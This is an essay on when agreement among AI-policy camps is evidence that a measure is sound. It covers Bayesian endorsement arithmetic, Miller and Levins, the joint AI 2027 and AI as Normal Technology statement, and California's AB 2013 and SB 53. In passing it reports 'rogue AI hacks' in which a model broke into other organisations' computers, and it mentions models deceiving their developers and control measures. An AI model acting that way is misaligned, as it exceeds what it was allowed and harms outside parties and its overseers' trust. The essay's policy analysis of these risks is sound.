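Suppose that 300 of 1,000 proposals are sound, and that each of four camps endorses a sound proposal with probability 0.8 and an unsound one with probability 0.5. Suppose also that the camps judge independently, so once we know whether a proposal is sound, learning one camp's verdict doesn't help us predict another's. All four camps then endorse a sound proposal with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and an unsound one with probability 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. About 123 sound proposals and 44 unsound ones therefore get unanimous support, so a unanimously endorsed proposal has about a 74 percent chance of being sound.

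Now suppose that three camps copy the fourth. All four then endorse the same 240 sound proposals and 350 unsound ones, so a unanimous proposal has only a 41 percent chance of being sound, the same as if only one camp had endorsed it.

If a committee instead rewrites every proposal until nobody objects, all 1,000 end up with four endorsements. Only 300 of them are sound, so a proposal with unanimous support still has a 30 percent chance of being sound. This assumes that rewriting doesn't change whether a proposal is sound. Rewriting might make a proposal better if the camps object to real defects, or worse if they object to the parts that would have hurt their own interests.

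Bayes' rule gives the same results more quickly if we work with odds. The starting odds are 3 to 7, and each independent endorsement multiplies them by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. A refusal multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, so one refusal cancels about two endorsements. If three independent camps endorse a goal and one refuses, the probability that it is sound is 41 percent, about the same as after a single endorsement.

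| How the endorsements came about | Chance that the goal is sound |
|---|---|
| Four camps judge independently | 74% |
| The same, but with a 10% chance that three camps copied the fourth | 64% |
| Two pairs of camps, each pair relying on a single source | 52% |
| Three camps copy the fourth | 41% |
| Four camps judge independently, but the goal costs them so little that they endorse 90% of sound goals and 85% of unsound ones | 35% |
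| An advocate asks ten independent groups and can name four that said yes | 34% |
| Drafters rewrite the goal until nobody objects | 30% |

A slight suspicion that camps copied each other makes their consensus much weaker evidence that a goal is sound, because copying camps unanimously support an unsound goal eight times as often as independent ones. Camps can also lose their independence without copying each other. If safety advocates and hawks both take their view of Chinese AI from one research group's estimate, a mistake in that estimate will mislead both.

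In the case of the ten groups, five of every six unsound goals would have at least four supporters, so a list that names only supporters is weak evidence that a goal is sound unless we also know who refused. Disclosure may be close to the 35 percent case, since a mild disclosure law places little burden on most camps whether or not it does any good.

Condorcet's jury theorems are a well-known argument for trusting majorities. Roughly, a large enough group will reach the right decision by majority vote if its members judge independently and enough of them are more likely to be right than wrong. But the philosopher Boaz Miller points out in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* that it is unclear which real groups meet these conditions, or how anyone could tell.

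### When an observer should conclude the opposite

Independent judgment also has a danger, which Mongin illustrates with an urn of many black balls and a few white ones, say one in ten. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer who has seen neither ball asks each person whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even (zero or two) or odd (one).

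Someone who has drawn a white ball will think the other person probably drew a black one, and will answer "odd" with 90 percent confidence. Someone who has drawn a black ball will answer "even". So if both people answer "odd", the observer can work out that both drew white balls and that the total is two, which is even. The two people agreed, and both reasoned correctly from what they had seen, but the observer should conclude the opposite of what they said.

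Averaging their forecasts doesn't help. Each camp gives "even" a 10 percent chance, so every weighted average is also 10 percent, while the correct figure is 100 percent. The earlier argument for using a mixture of the camps' probabilities therefore fails when the camps have evidence they haven't shared.

Mongin thinks this kind of problem is likely whenever people form their views from different private information and don't share their conclusions with each other, and the observer knows only those conclusions. If the two people in the example heard each other's answers, each would realise that the other had drawn a white ball. Both would change their answer to "even", and the observer could then believe them.

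Mongin and Pivato (2019) give a simpler version in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*. Somebody draws a card from a pack with one joker. Alice learns privately that the card is not from a black suit, and Bob learns privately that it is not from a red suit. Each thinks there is a 96 percent chance it is an ordinary card, and both would gladly bet on that together. But a card from neither a black nor a red suit must be the joker. Mongin and Pivato call this complementary ignorance. Alice and Bob want the same thing and give the joker the same probability, so their agreement would pass the no-betting condition, which only rules out agreements between people who are in effect betting against each other.

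Something similar could happen in AI policy. Suppose a safety advocate has seen a confidential test in which a model designed a dangerous pathogen, but believes no terrorist group has a laboratory that could make it. A hawk has seen intelligence that one group has such a laboratory, but believes no model can design a dangerous pathogen. Both might accept a plan to let anyone download the model, but each would oppose it if they knew what the other knew. Counting their endorsements would make the plan look safer than either camp's evidence does.

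Camps can avoid this by comparing their evidence, though they then become less independent. According to Miller, some psychological studies find that open criticism moves groups towards the truth, while others find that discussion makes groups more extreme. It is probably best for each camp to write down its verdict and evidence before meeting the others, so that an observer can see what the camps thought separately and what they concluded together.

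### What else could explain the agreement

Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that an outsider may infer that a claim is true from experts' agreement only if the best explanation of their agreement is that they know it. The outsider therefore has to rule out other explanations, such as luck, a bias that misleads everyone, or a motive for appearing united. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists published a united report on atomic radiation although they disagreed about which doses were safe. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

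Agreement among very different groups does not rule out these explanations. Such groups are unlikely to share a bias, but different biases can push people towards the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, for example, doctors believed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, for reasons that had little to do with one another. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused ulcers, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies earned more from patients who took antacids for years than they would from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984, Barry Marshall tried to change doctors' minds by infecting himself with the bacteria and curing himself with antibiotics.

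Groups with views on many subjects are also bound to agree on some by accident. Miller's example is that leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about the most basic doctrines but all reject homosexuality, which in Miller's view does not make their position more credible. Accidental agreement is easy to imagine in AI policy too. A laboratory that already publishes system cards loses little if the law requires them, and an accelerationist may accept the same law if it overrides stricter state laws.

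Miller sets three conditions for trusting a consensus, each a matter of degree. One, social calibration, requires the parties to mean the same thing by their key terms and to accept the same standards of evidence. A 1994 United Nations conference in Cairo probably failed this condition, because its consensus document left phrases such as "reproductive rights" open to several interpretations. Another, apparent consilience of evidence, requires different kinds of evidence to point the same way, with nobody ignoring or suppressing evidence that seems to point elsewhere.

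The remaining condition is social diversity. Suppose several kinds of study all found that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and then we learned that tobacco companies had paid for every one. We would stop trusting the consensus, even if we could find nothing wrong with the studies. Jacob Stegenga objects that diversity matters only because it tends to bring in more evidence and better scrutiny, and that strict methods for assessing evidence could do the same. Perhaps they could in medicine, but we have no agreed methods like that for judging an AI law, so it seems wise to check who is behind a consensus as well as what evidence they cite.

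Miller was writing about scientists who agree on a fact, but calibration is much harder for the camps in AI policy. For example, when Data & Society objected to an oversight scheme that relied on laboratory tests, it was partly disputing what counts as evidence.

### Agreement between models

The ecologist Richard Levins faced a similar problem with mathematical models. Nobody could measure everything that affects a wild population, so every usable model contained assumptions its builder knew to be false. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), he suggested studying the same question with several models that simplify nature in different ways. If they all give a similar result, that result probably does not depend on any one simplification.

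For example, Levins wanted to know how species evolve when their environment is unpredictable. One of his models had two distinct habitats, another had a continuous range of conditions, and a third added a simple genetic mechanism. All three supported the conclusion that such species evolve to live in a wider range of conditions.

But Levins also gave an example of misleading agreement. Two models implied that species capable of growing quickly would have smaller populations on average. Levins found that they agreed because both contained the same unintended assumption, that fast-growing species also decline faster when overcrowded. That may or may not be true in nature, and adding an outside predator to the simpler model could reverse the result.

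In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) replied that comparing models with each other is not a test against nature and can confirm a result only in unusual circumstances. The clearest case is when we know that one of the models is true, because whatever they all imply must then be true. According to Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, Orzack and Sober concluded that the idea of robustness lacked a proper definition. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that all models are partly false and that a conclusion is still more reliable when several of them support it.

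Harris notes that philosophers still disagree about this. Some defenders of Levins require the models' simplifying assumptions to be independent in almost the same sense as the camps in the calculation. If the result is true, deriving it with one assumption must not change the chance of deriving it with another. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts Harris's points that models which agree violate this condition and that a result they share may be false, but it still finds some value in showing that they agree.

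Each camp's picture of the future is a model with some false assumptions, so both sides of this dispute apply to AI policy. When very different pictures support the same policy, Levins's argument is a reason to take notice, and Orzack and Sober's is a reason to check which assumptions the pictures all share, such as that the leading developers will stay in business.

### The joint statement of November 2025

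The best test case in AI policy is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in Asterisk that the teams behind those two works wrote together. It grew out of the July 2025 workshop where some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, wrote a first draft based on conversations with the others, and they rewrote it a few times until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

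The rewriting resembles the committee in the calculation, whose unanimous texts were no better than any others. The workshop is stronger evidence, because the people there were trying to disagree and had no text to defend. The statement as a whole falls somewhere in between, since we can't tell which points were dropped.

The paper's advice goes well beyond disclosure and audits. It calls for more research on alignment, which means training AI to behave as people intend, but it also recommends treating every system as possibly misaligned and never relying on alignment alone. It opposes letting current AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres without human direction. It recommends that auditors test models during training as well as at the end, and it supports safe harbours that encourage independent safety research. It also describes the spread of AI through the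 economy as generally good, and recommends that governments watch for any company whose AI is rapidly improving itself in secret.

Some of this agreement rests on different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor think that ways of controlling AI from outside will help manage its effects even if alignment is imperfect. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree about weaker systems but expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. So the two teams can endorse the same research today but would probably disagree about how much to rely on it later.

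The paper claims that many actions are sensible "in any possible future world", but it doesn't go through the worlds one by one, as that claim would require. It comes closest on secrecy, which it says would obstruct oversight and coordination however transformative AI turns out to be.

By Miller's standards, the statement does well on calibration. It defines "strong AGI" because people use the term in different ways. The two sides also rely on different evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at about fifty uses of software to predict individuals' behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replied that this was the wrong place to look, because individuals were adopting AI without waiting for their institutions. It cited a study in which 76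 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. When people who read the evidence so differently support the same policy, one bad data set is unlikely to have misled them all.

The statement is much weaker on diversity. A handful of researchers wrote it after talking to each other for months, and they differ mainly in their forecasts. Of the six claims the AI Futures Project disputed, four concern how fast AI will advance or spread, whether superintelligence is possible, and whether people can control AI without aligning it. The other two, about how much attention to give to speculative or distant risks, are partly a matter of values. The researchers' agreement is therefore hardly any evidence about people with different goals.

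No accelerationists or national-security hawks took part, and hawks might well have objected to some of the advice. Under the proposal, information about the latest AI capabilities, and about the techniques companies use to control their models, would reach the public quickly. A hawk would point out that the Chinese government would get it just as quickly, and might prefer confidential reports to American officials. The hawks' possible opposition is a political problem for the proposal. Their absence also leaves a gap in the evidence for it, because they are the people most likely to know how a rival would use the information.

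Before the statement came out, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why they wanted shared policies rather than a shared forecast. They wrote that each team has a coherent view of how technology changes society, and that mixing the two could produce an inconsistent one. They added that if their own view is wrong, it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. By that reasoning, a policy halfway between the two teams' preferences might not suit the future either team expects.

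### What happened to the shared forecasts

The agreement also covered some predictions, so we can check how reliable it was. All the co-authors expected that in early 2029 the world would probably look much as it did in 2025, and that "AIs will not be able to independently discover new science".

That forecast was out of date in less than a year. Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. According to The Record, Anthropic published four papers in November on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. An internal model had found the results, which include a new attack.

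The forecast about benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, held up better. It was that AI would match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and that it was possible AI would do so by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. By late 2026, models had largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025. The testing organisation METR reported in November that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding and optimization tasks. The forecast deserves only moderate credit, because a claim that something is possible is hard to get wrong.

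The mistake about science is more revealing because both teams made it, even though one was famous for expecting fast progress. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November they had made these dates two to four years later, citing events and improvements to their forecasting model. Both teams saw the same public models and test scores in 2025, which may be why they were wrong in the same direction.

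This should somewhat reduce our confidence in what the two teams agree on. With the numbers used earlier, two independent endorsements give a goal a 52 percent chance of being sound. If we treat the two teams as one source, the chance falls to 41 percent, which is still above the initial 30 percent.

A mistaken forecast also doesn't make the advice wrong unless the advice depends on it. The case for telling the public about safety incidents never depended on AI being bad at science. The case for monitoring companies' secret work is now stronger, because outsiders could not use the model that solved the mathematics problems. Keeping AI away from the controls of nuclear weapons looks at least as sensible as it did before.

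The advice to help AI spread through the economy should be reconsidered. It was based on the view that wide use would help defenders as well as bring economic benefits, and there is some support for this. In July 2026, Anthropic described how one of its models, working with one researcher, had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. Nobody had deployed HAWK yet, and its designers withdrew it the next day. But an attacker with the same model might have kept the weakness secret until the standard was in use. Now that AI can make discoveries of this kind, whether spreading such models is good depends much more on who gets them first.

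Whether a recommendation is sound also depends on timing. If the paper assumed that AI would not discover new science before 2029, it could reasonably allow several years of preparation for audits and government testing. Its recommendations may still be right, but on a schedule that is now too slow.

The statement's advice has therefore mostly held up after a development that neither team expected so soon. This gives some support to the claim about "any possible future world", but it covers only one new world and rests on judgment, because nobody has yet measured how much harm the recommended measures prevent there.

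### RAND's attempt

Predd, Baker and colleagues at RAND took a different approach in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (March 2026). They argued that, to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way for people and AI to coexist in which people keep meaningful control over their lives and choices. In their view, it also needs a global security system stable enough to give people the chance to build that coexistence. These two needs depend on each other, and the researchers hoped this framework would turn a polarised debate into work on concrete strategies.

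This covers more ground than the joint statement in one respect, because it addresses international security, which hawks care about most. But it is weaker evidence that a goal is sound. The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams were public opponents who signed the same recommendations, while Predd and colleagues are five researchers at one institution describing what they think all sides need. Until the camps respond, their paper is closer to a single endorsement than to a consensus.

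The goals are also so general that agreement on them would not help distinguish good policies from bad ones. An accelerationist and a safety advocate could both endorse the RAND goal of people keeping meaningful control, yet propose opposite laws. The accelerationist could argue that this control requires democracies to build advanced AI first, while the safety advocate could argue that it requires everyone to slow down.

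General goals have an advantage when the parties barely trust each other. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai praised the RAND paper for offering new insights into global governance and approved of its emphasis on human agency and on keeping options open. This shows that researchers in China and at an American institute with long-standing ties to the military can describe the problem in similar terms, which is useful to know. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it wants to establish "analytic common ground" of this kind so that people can move past arguments about definitions. But a Chinese university can welcome the goal of a stable security system without endorsing any particular limit on chips or models, and the two governments would have to negotiate a particular limit.

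## Shared words with different contents

People who agree on a word can also want different laws. Nearly everyone in AI policy supports "transparency", but the word doesn't specify who must disclose, what, to whom, when, or what happens if they refuse. If each of these five questions had only three possible answers, there would be 243 different transparency laws, and two camps that both favour transparency might not want any of the same ones. These gaps are easier to miss than those in RAND's goal of people keeping meaningful control, because "transparency" sounds more specific.

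### What each camp means by transparency

Ethics advocates mostly want information for the people whom an AI system affects. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their systems. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued in *AB 2013* (2024), its analysis of the bill, that whether an AI's outputs are useful and fair depends entirely on that data, so people who know nothing about it cannot choose sensibly between products. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, lets employers use hiring software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. This duty falls on the employer, who may know very little about how the software works.

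Safety advocates want to know what companies are doing to prevent a disaster. California's SB 53, a narrower law passed after the governor vetoed SB 1047, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state's emergency office.

Hawks prefer disclosures that a rival cannot read. President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI told the National Security Agency to develop a way to run rapid classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks. In this version of disclosure, the developer gives officials access to a model, the officials keep the test results, and the public learns little or nothing.

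Accelerationists are most comfortable with documents that a customer might ask for anyway. Under President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing, companies that sell language models to the government can disclose test results or the models' standing instructions to show that they are open about any ideological judgments built into the models. Agencies are supposed to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where they can. A company that does not want the contract does not have to disclose anything.

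Few people want only their own camp's version. Andreessen Horowitz's national standard, for example, would be compulsory. But an ethics advocate who campaigned for transparency and got the hawks' version would gain almost nothing.

### Two California laws

California has enacted both the training-data version, in AB 2013, and the catastrophic-risk version, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The two laws differ on almost every point. Popular AI (2026) explains AB 2013 in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

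| | AB 2013 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who discloses | Anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, whatever their size | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million a year |
| What | Twelve topics about the training data, such as where it came from and whether it includes protected works or personal information | A plan for managing catastrophic risks, a report on each new model, summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models, and critical safety incidents |
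| To whom | The public | The public gets the plan and model reports; the Office of Emergency Services gets the rest, exempt from public-records requests |
| When | Before each release or substantial update | Model reports by the time of release; internal-use summaries normally every three months; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Exceptions | Systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies | Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must explain why |
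| Penalty | None of its own; the state would probably use its unfair competition law | Up to $1 million per violation |

A developer could fully comply with either law without disclosing anything the other requires. A novelist could learn from an AB 2013 summary that the training data included copyrighted books, but would have to look in an SB 53 report to find out whether the model can help build a weapon.

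SB 53 contains a third version of transparency. Every developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, must publish seven basic facts about a new model: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. This is very close to what Andreessen Horowitz wants from a national standard, but the firm disliked state laws of this kind. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for the firm, argues that many state bills, including proposals in California and New York, risk imposing out-of-state costs that far outweigh their local benefits. People can therefore agree on which facts developers should disclose and still disagree about which government may require the disclosure.

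The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 sets no particular standard for its disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But a large developer must follow the plan it publishes and can be fined for breaking it. This gives the law more force than its title suggests, though it constrains a company less if its plan promises little.

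Training-data disclosure can mean very different things. An illustrator who wants to know whether a model learned from one of her drawings will probably not find out from an AB 2013 summary. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources, such as public material, partners, users and synthetic data, and gives a starting date of around 2018. A stronger California proposal, AB 412, would let copyright holders ask whether a developer had used their work, according to the Transparency Coalition's *TCAI, SAG-AFTRA back AI Copyright Transparency Act in Sacramento*. An artist would call that kind of answer transparency, while a developer might consider an AB 2013 summary transparent enough.

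### Who supported and opposed them

A wide coalition supported SB 53. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists as supporters safety groups such as the AI Futures Project and Redwood Research, the state labour federation, Oakland Privacy, and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before the final votes. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology associations TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association were among those that opposed it. Another industry group, the Chamber of Progress, called the bill's definition of catastrophic risk vague and warned that malicious actors could exploit the weaknesses that companies disclosed. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7.

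The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded support for AB 2013 from organised labour and the Transparency Coalition, and opposition from business associations. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA joined a letter urging the governor to sign the bill, according to the Transparency Coalition (2024). Both chambers passed it unanimously, by 75–0 and 38–0, according to the Transparency Coalition's *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom's desk*. These votes are very weak evidence of whether the companies that had to comply agreed with the bill.

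Elon Musk's company xAI sued three days before California's training data law took effect in January 2026. In its complaint, xAI calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continues, though the Institute for Law & AI notes that he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could eventually win on free speech grounds. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal of that refusal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, so developers must still comply.

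The Knight First Amendment Institute is among the law's defenders in court, and argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that disclosure helps people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed another brief, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). Even safety advocates with no interest in training data have a practical reason to care about the result, because SB 53 also compels companies to publish information, and a broad ruling for xAI could help someone challenge it. The two laws have very little content in common, but a court might judge them by the same test.

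SB 53 remains in force, and California may extend it. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to draft recommendations on measures including mandatory outside verification and wider incident reporting.

### Contested concepts, boundary objects and deliberate ambiguity

In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as democracy, art and social justice. Democracy is widely considered good, and it has several parts, including elections, equality and participation. People rank these parts differently and can defend their rankings with good reasons, so they can argue indefinitely without anyone being confused. Gallie added that they must all look back to an original example whose authority they accept. Otherwise they might be using one word for two different things.

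Fairness fits this description well. Issues in Science and Technology's *What Do We Want From AI?* points out that everyone supports fairness in the abstract but people disagree vehemently about it in practice, as in the long dispute over affirmative action. Transparency fits less well. An ethics advocate would agree that a confidential incident report discloses something but would want a different document for other readers, which is a disagreement about policy more than about the word's meaning.

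In a 1989 paper, the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer studied how people cooperated without agreeing at a zoology museum in Berkeley in the early twentieth century. The museum's director wanted evidence about evolution, amateur collectors wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife, and trappers wanted to be paid. They could work together partly because they all used the same standard forms to record where and when an animal was caught. Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects. Each group can use a boundary object in its own way, but everyone still recognises it as the same thing.

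People can use the same system card without agreeing on which part of it is important. SB 53 lets developers put the required information about a model in a system card, so a safety researcher can look up the dangerous-capability results in the same document that a business reads to check which uses the developer allows.

Negotiators who know they disagree may use deliberate ambiguity, choosing words that each side can read in its own way. In 1967, the United Nations Security Council called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel pointed out that the English text does not contain "the territories" or "all territories". Arab governments read the resolution as requiring a full withdrawal, which is an easier reading of the French phrase "des territoires". Clearer wording might well have prevented the unanimous vote, but the dispute about what the Council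 meant continues.

People who argue over a contested concept know that they disagree, and people who share a boundary object can usually leave their disagreement unresolved because each finds the object useful. An ambiguous text only postpones a choice that someone must make when applying it, possibly a judge whom none of the parties chose. AB 2013 may end up leaving such a choice to a judge, although there is no evidence that legislators were vague on purpose. It requires a "high-level summary" without specifying how much detail is enough. While the bill was pending, SIIA, a software industry association, complained that "training" and "developer" were also unclear. Two years later, one of the appeal judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

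### Renaming the safety institutes

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* objects to reserving the word "safety" for the risk of human extinction, because this implies that biased AI is not a safety matter for the people it harms. For a while, governments could avoid choosing between the narrow and broad meanings. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and the British institute's original remit covered effects on society as well as dangerous capabilities.

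In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study crimes such as fraud and the creation of child abuse images. It kept its staff and continued to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and to study how people might lose control of AI. That summer it also launched an international fund for alignment research. The change removed part of the remit that mattered to the ethics camp but kept almost all of the safety camp's work under the new name.

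The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". Its new tasks included looking for back doors and covert influence in foreign AI, and guarding against what the department considered burdensome regulation of American technology abroad. Despite the new name, the government did not give up on oversight. The centre stayed inside the same standards agency and continued to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with their developers.

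Officials can also use labels to appeal to different audiences. The Governor of California (2025) summarised SB 53 under headings that included transparency, innovation and safety. The summary put the duty to publish plans under transparency and the duty to report incidents under safety, although both are duties to disclose. The innovation heading covered a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, which is unrelated to either duty.

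### Writing the measure out in full

An analyst can find out whether camps agree on more than a word by writing out the measure in full and asking them again. For a disclosure requirement, the text should name who discloses what, to whom, by when, with what exceptions and what penalty. A camp that then withdraws its support was supporting only the word or had a different measure in mind.

SIIA failed this test with AB 2013. It said it supported transparency, but it opposed the bill as written and wanted it to cover only high-risk systems. Writing out a measure can also divide people who usually agree. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which examines the laws in California, New York and Illinois, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point". *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, from the R Street Institute, another free-market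 think tank, warns that SB 53's detailed reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities.

Published safety plans have attracted more agreement than most versions of transparency. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on them in state laws and bills, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation and international meetings have shifted their focus from safety to investment and adoption. Because these plans are a fairly specific measure, agreement on them is more informative than general support for transparency.

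A refusal can be misleading too. The Chamber of Progress's letter attacked a $100 million threshold for training costs that is not in the final law. Groups also exaggerate their objections to win concessions. It therefore helps to ask which clause would have to change, because sometimes a small change is enough. SB 53 lets developers redact details from their reports to protect national security, which may partly reassure a hawk who worries about China reading them.

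SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. In the part on reporting, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts only if it results in death or injury. In the part that protects whistleblowers, it also counts if it results in damage to property. Two legislators could therefore quote the law accurately and still disagree about whether a theft of weights that damaged only property was an incident.

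### The case for vague words

Precise definitions can also leave out important cases. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls this a mistake. Under the law's definitions, a model that breaks into another organisation's computers may not cause a reportable incident if nobody is hurt and the damage is below $1 billion. The main exception is a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Legislators in 2025 could not list everything models would do a year later. A looser duty to report "serious incidents", with an agency deciding which ones count, might have covered the hack.

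Vague words can also get an institution started. Britain hired researchers to work on "safety" before it had settled which harms mattered most, and by the time it narrowed the remit, it already had people who knew how to test models. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology gives a similar account of older American regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration, which grew out of widespread dismay at fake medicines and adulterated food. But the essay is scornful of the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that AI executives and scientists signed in 2023, and questions how it reduces any risk. A shared value is much more useful when an agency has the staff and authority to turn it into rules.

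The best argument for leaving questions open is that evidence may settle them later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026, with Scott Singer and others), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, describes a dilemma in which governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 responds by letting companies design their own precautions and requiring them to disclose the evidence. The state still has to decide how detailed the companies' plans should be and how to sort incident reports, but work has begun, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. One of the guide's co-authors now works at the emergency office that receives the reports.

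SB 53 also requires California's technology department to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Scheduling a review is much safer than hoping that somebody will eventually clarify a vague word. Evidence could show whether the computing threshold covers the right models, but not how much weight to give an artist's wish to know about training data against a company's wish to keep it secret. Delaying that choice mostly helps those who prefer the current rules.

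Vagueness is also harder to justify once a law carries penalties, because a company cannot reliably obey a duty that nobody has defined. xAI makes this complaint about AB 2013, alongside its free-speech argument. A legislature could address much of this complaint by starting with a broad duty to report and no fines, then adding penalties after an agency has published examples of what companies must report.

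## Policies that produce information about which future is coming

Camps that expect different futures can still agree to find out which one is coming. The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams ended their joint essay in Asterisk by calling for metrics that would distinguish their two futures early, and said they were working on some together. An information-generating policy is a measure that mainly produces knowledge about AI, such as testing, disclosure or incident reporting. Such policies are probably the strongest candidates for being both robust across possible worlds and acceptable to every camp.

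### What a test is worth

Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company go ahead with a new AI system. Going ahead scores +10 if the system is safe and −30 if it is dangerous. Restricting the system scores 0 either way. Going ahead is the better choice if the chance of danger is below 25 percent.

One camp puts that chance at 10 percent, expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 from going ahead, and would proceed. Another camp puts it at 60 percent, expects 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 30 = −14, and would restrict.

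Suppose a free test always gives the right answer. Both camps would go ahead after a clean result and restrict after a bad one. The first camp then expects 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 3 more than without the test, and the second expects 0.4 × 10 = 4 instead of 0. Both want the test, although the first expects a clean result and the second expects a bad one. The test would protect the first camp against an accident it considers unlikely, and could let the second use a system it would otherwise have given up.

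The test also does no harm in either world. If the company would otherwise have gone ahead, the test changes the outcome from −30 to 0 in the dangerous world and has no effect in the safe one. If the government would otherwise have restricted the system, the test changes the outcome from 0 to 10 in the safe world and has no effect in the dangerous one. Neither camp relies on the other's forecast being wrong, whereas both did in the first illustration about chip export controls.

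The British mathematician I. J. Good published a general proof in 1967. Someone who receives free information can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway, so having it cannot lower the score they expect. If *u*(*x*, *s*) is the score of option *x* in world *s*, and *t* is the result of the test, then

E[max E(*u*(*x*, *s*) | *t*)] ≥ max E(*u*(*x*, *s*)),

where each maximum is over the options. On the left, the decision-maker picks the best option after seeing each result. On the right, they have to pick one option for all results. The two sides are equal when no result would change the choice. An ethics advocate who would oppose a system even if it were safe, because it gives one company too much power, therefore gains nothing from a safety test.

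Good's result applies to one rational person, and it guarantees only that information won't make that person's decisions worse on average, judged by their own beliefs. The information must also be free, arrive in time and provoke no reaction from anyone else. In AI policy, all of these conditions fail fairly often.

### Tests that make mistakes

Suppose the test catches only half of dangerous systems but never raises a false alarm. The first camp sees a 90 percent chance that the system is safe, a 5 percent chance that it is dangerous and the test catches it, and a 5 percent chance that it is dangerous and the test misses it. The expected value is then 9 − 1.5 = 7.5, which is 1.5 more than without the test. The second camp would still put the chance of danger at 43 percent after a clean result (0.3 out of 0.7) and would restrict the system anyway, so the test is worth nothing to that camp.

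| Share of dangerous systems caught | Worth to the camp at 10% | Worth to the camp at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 0.4 |
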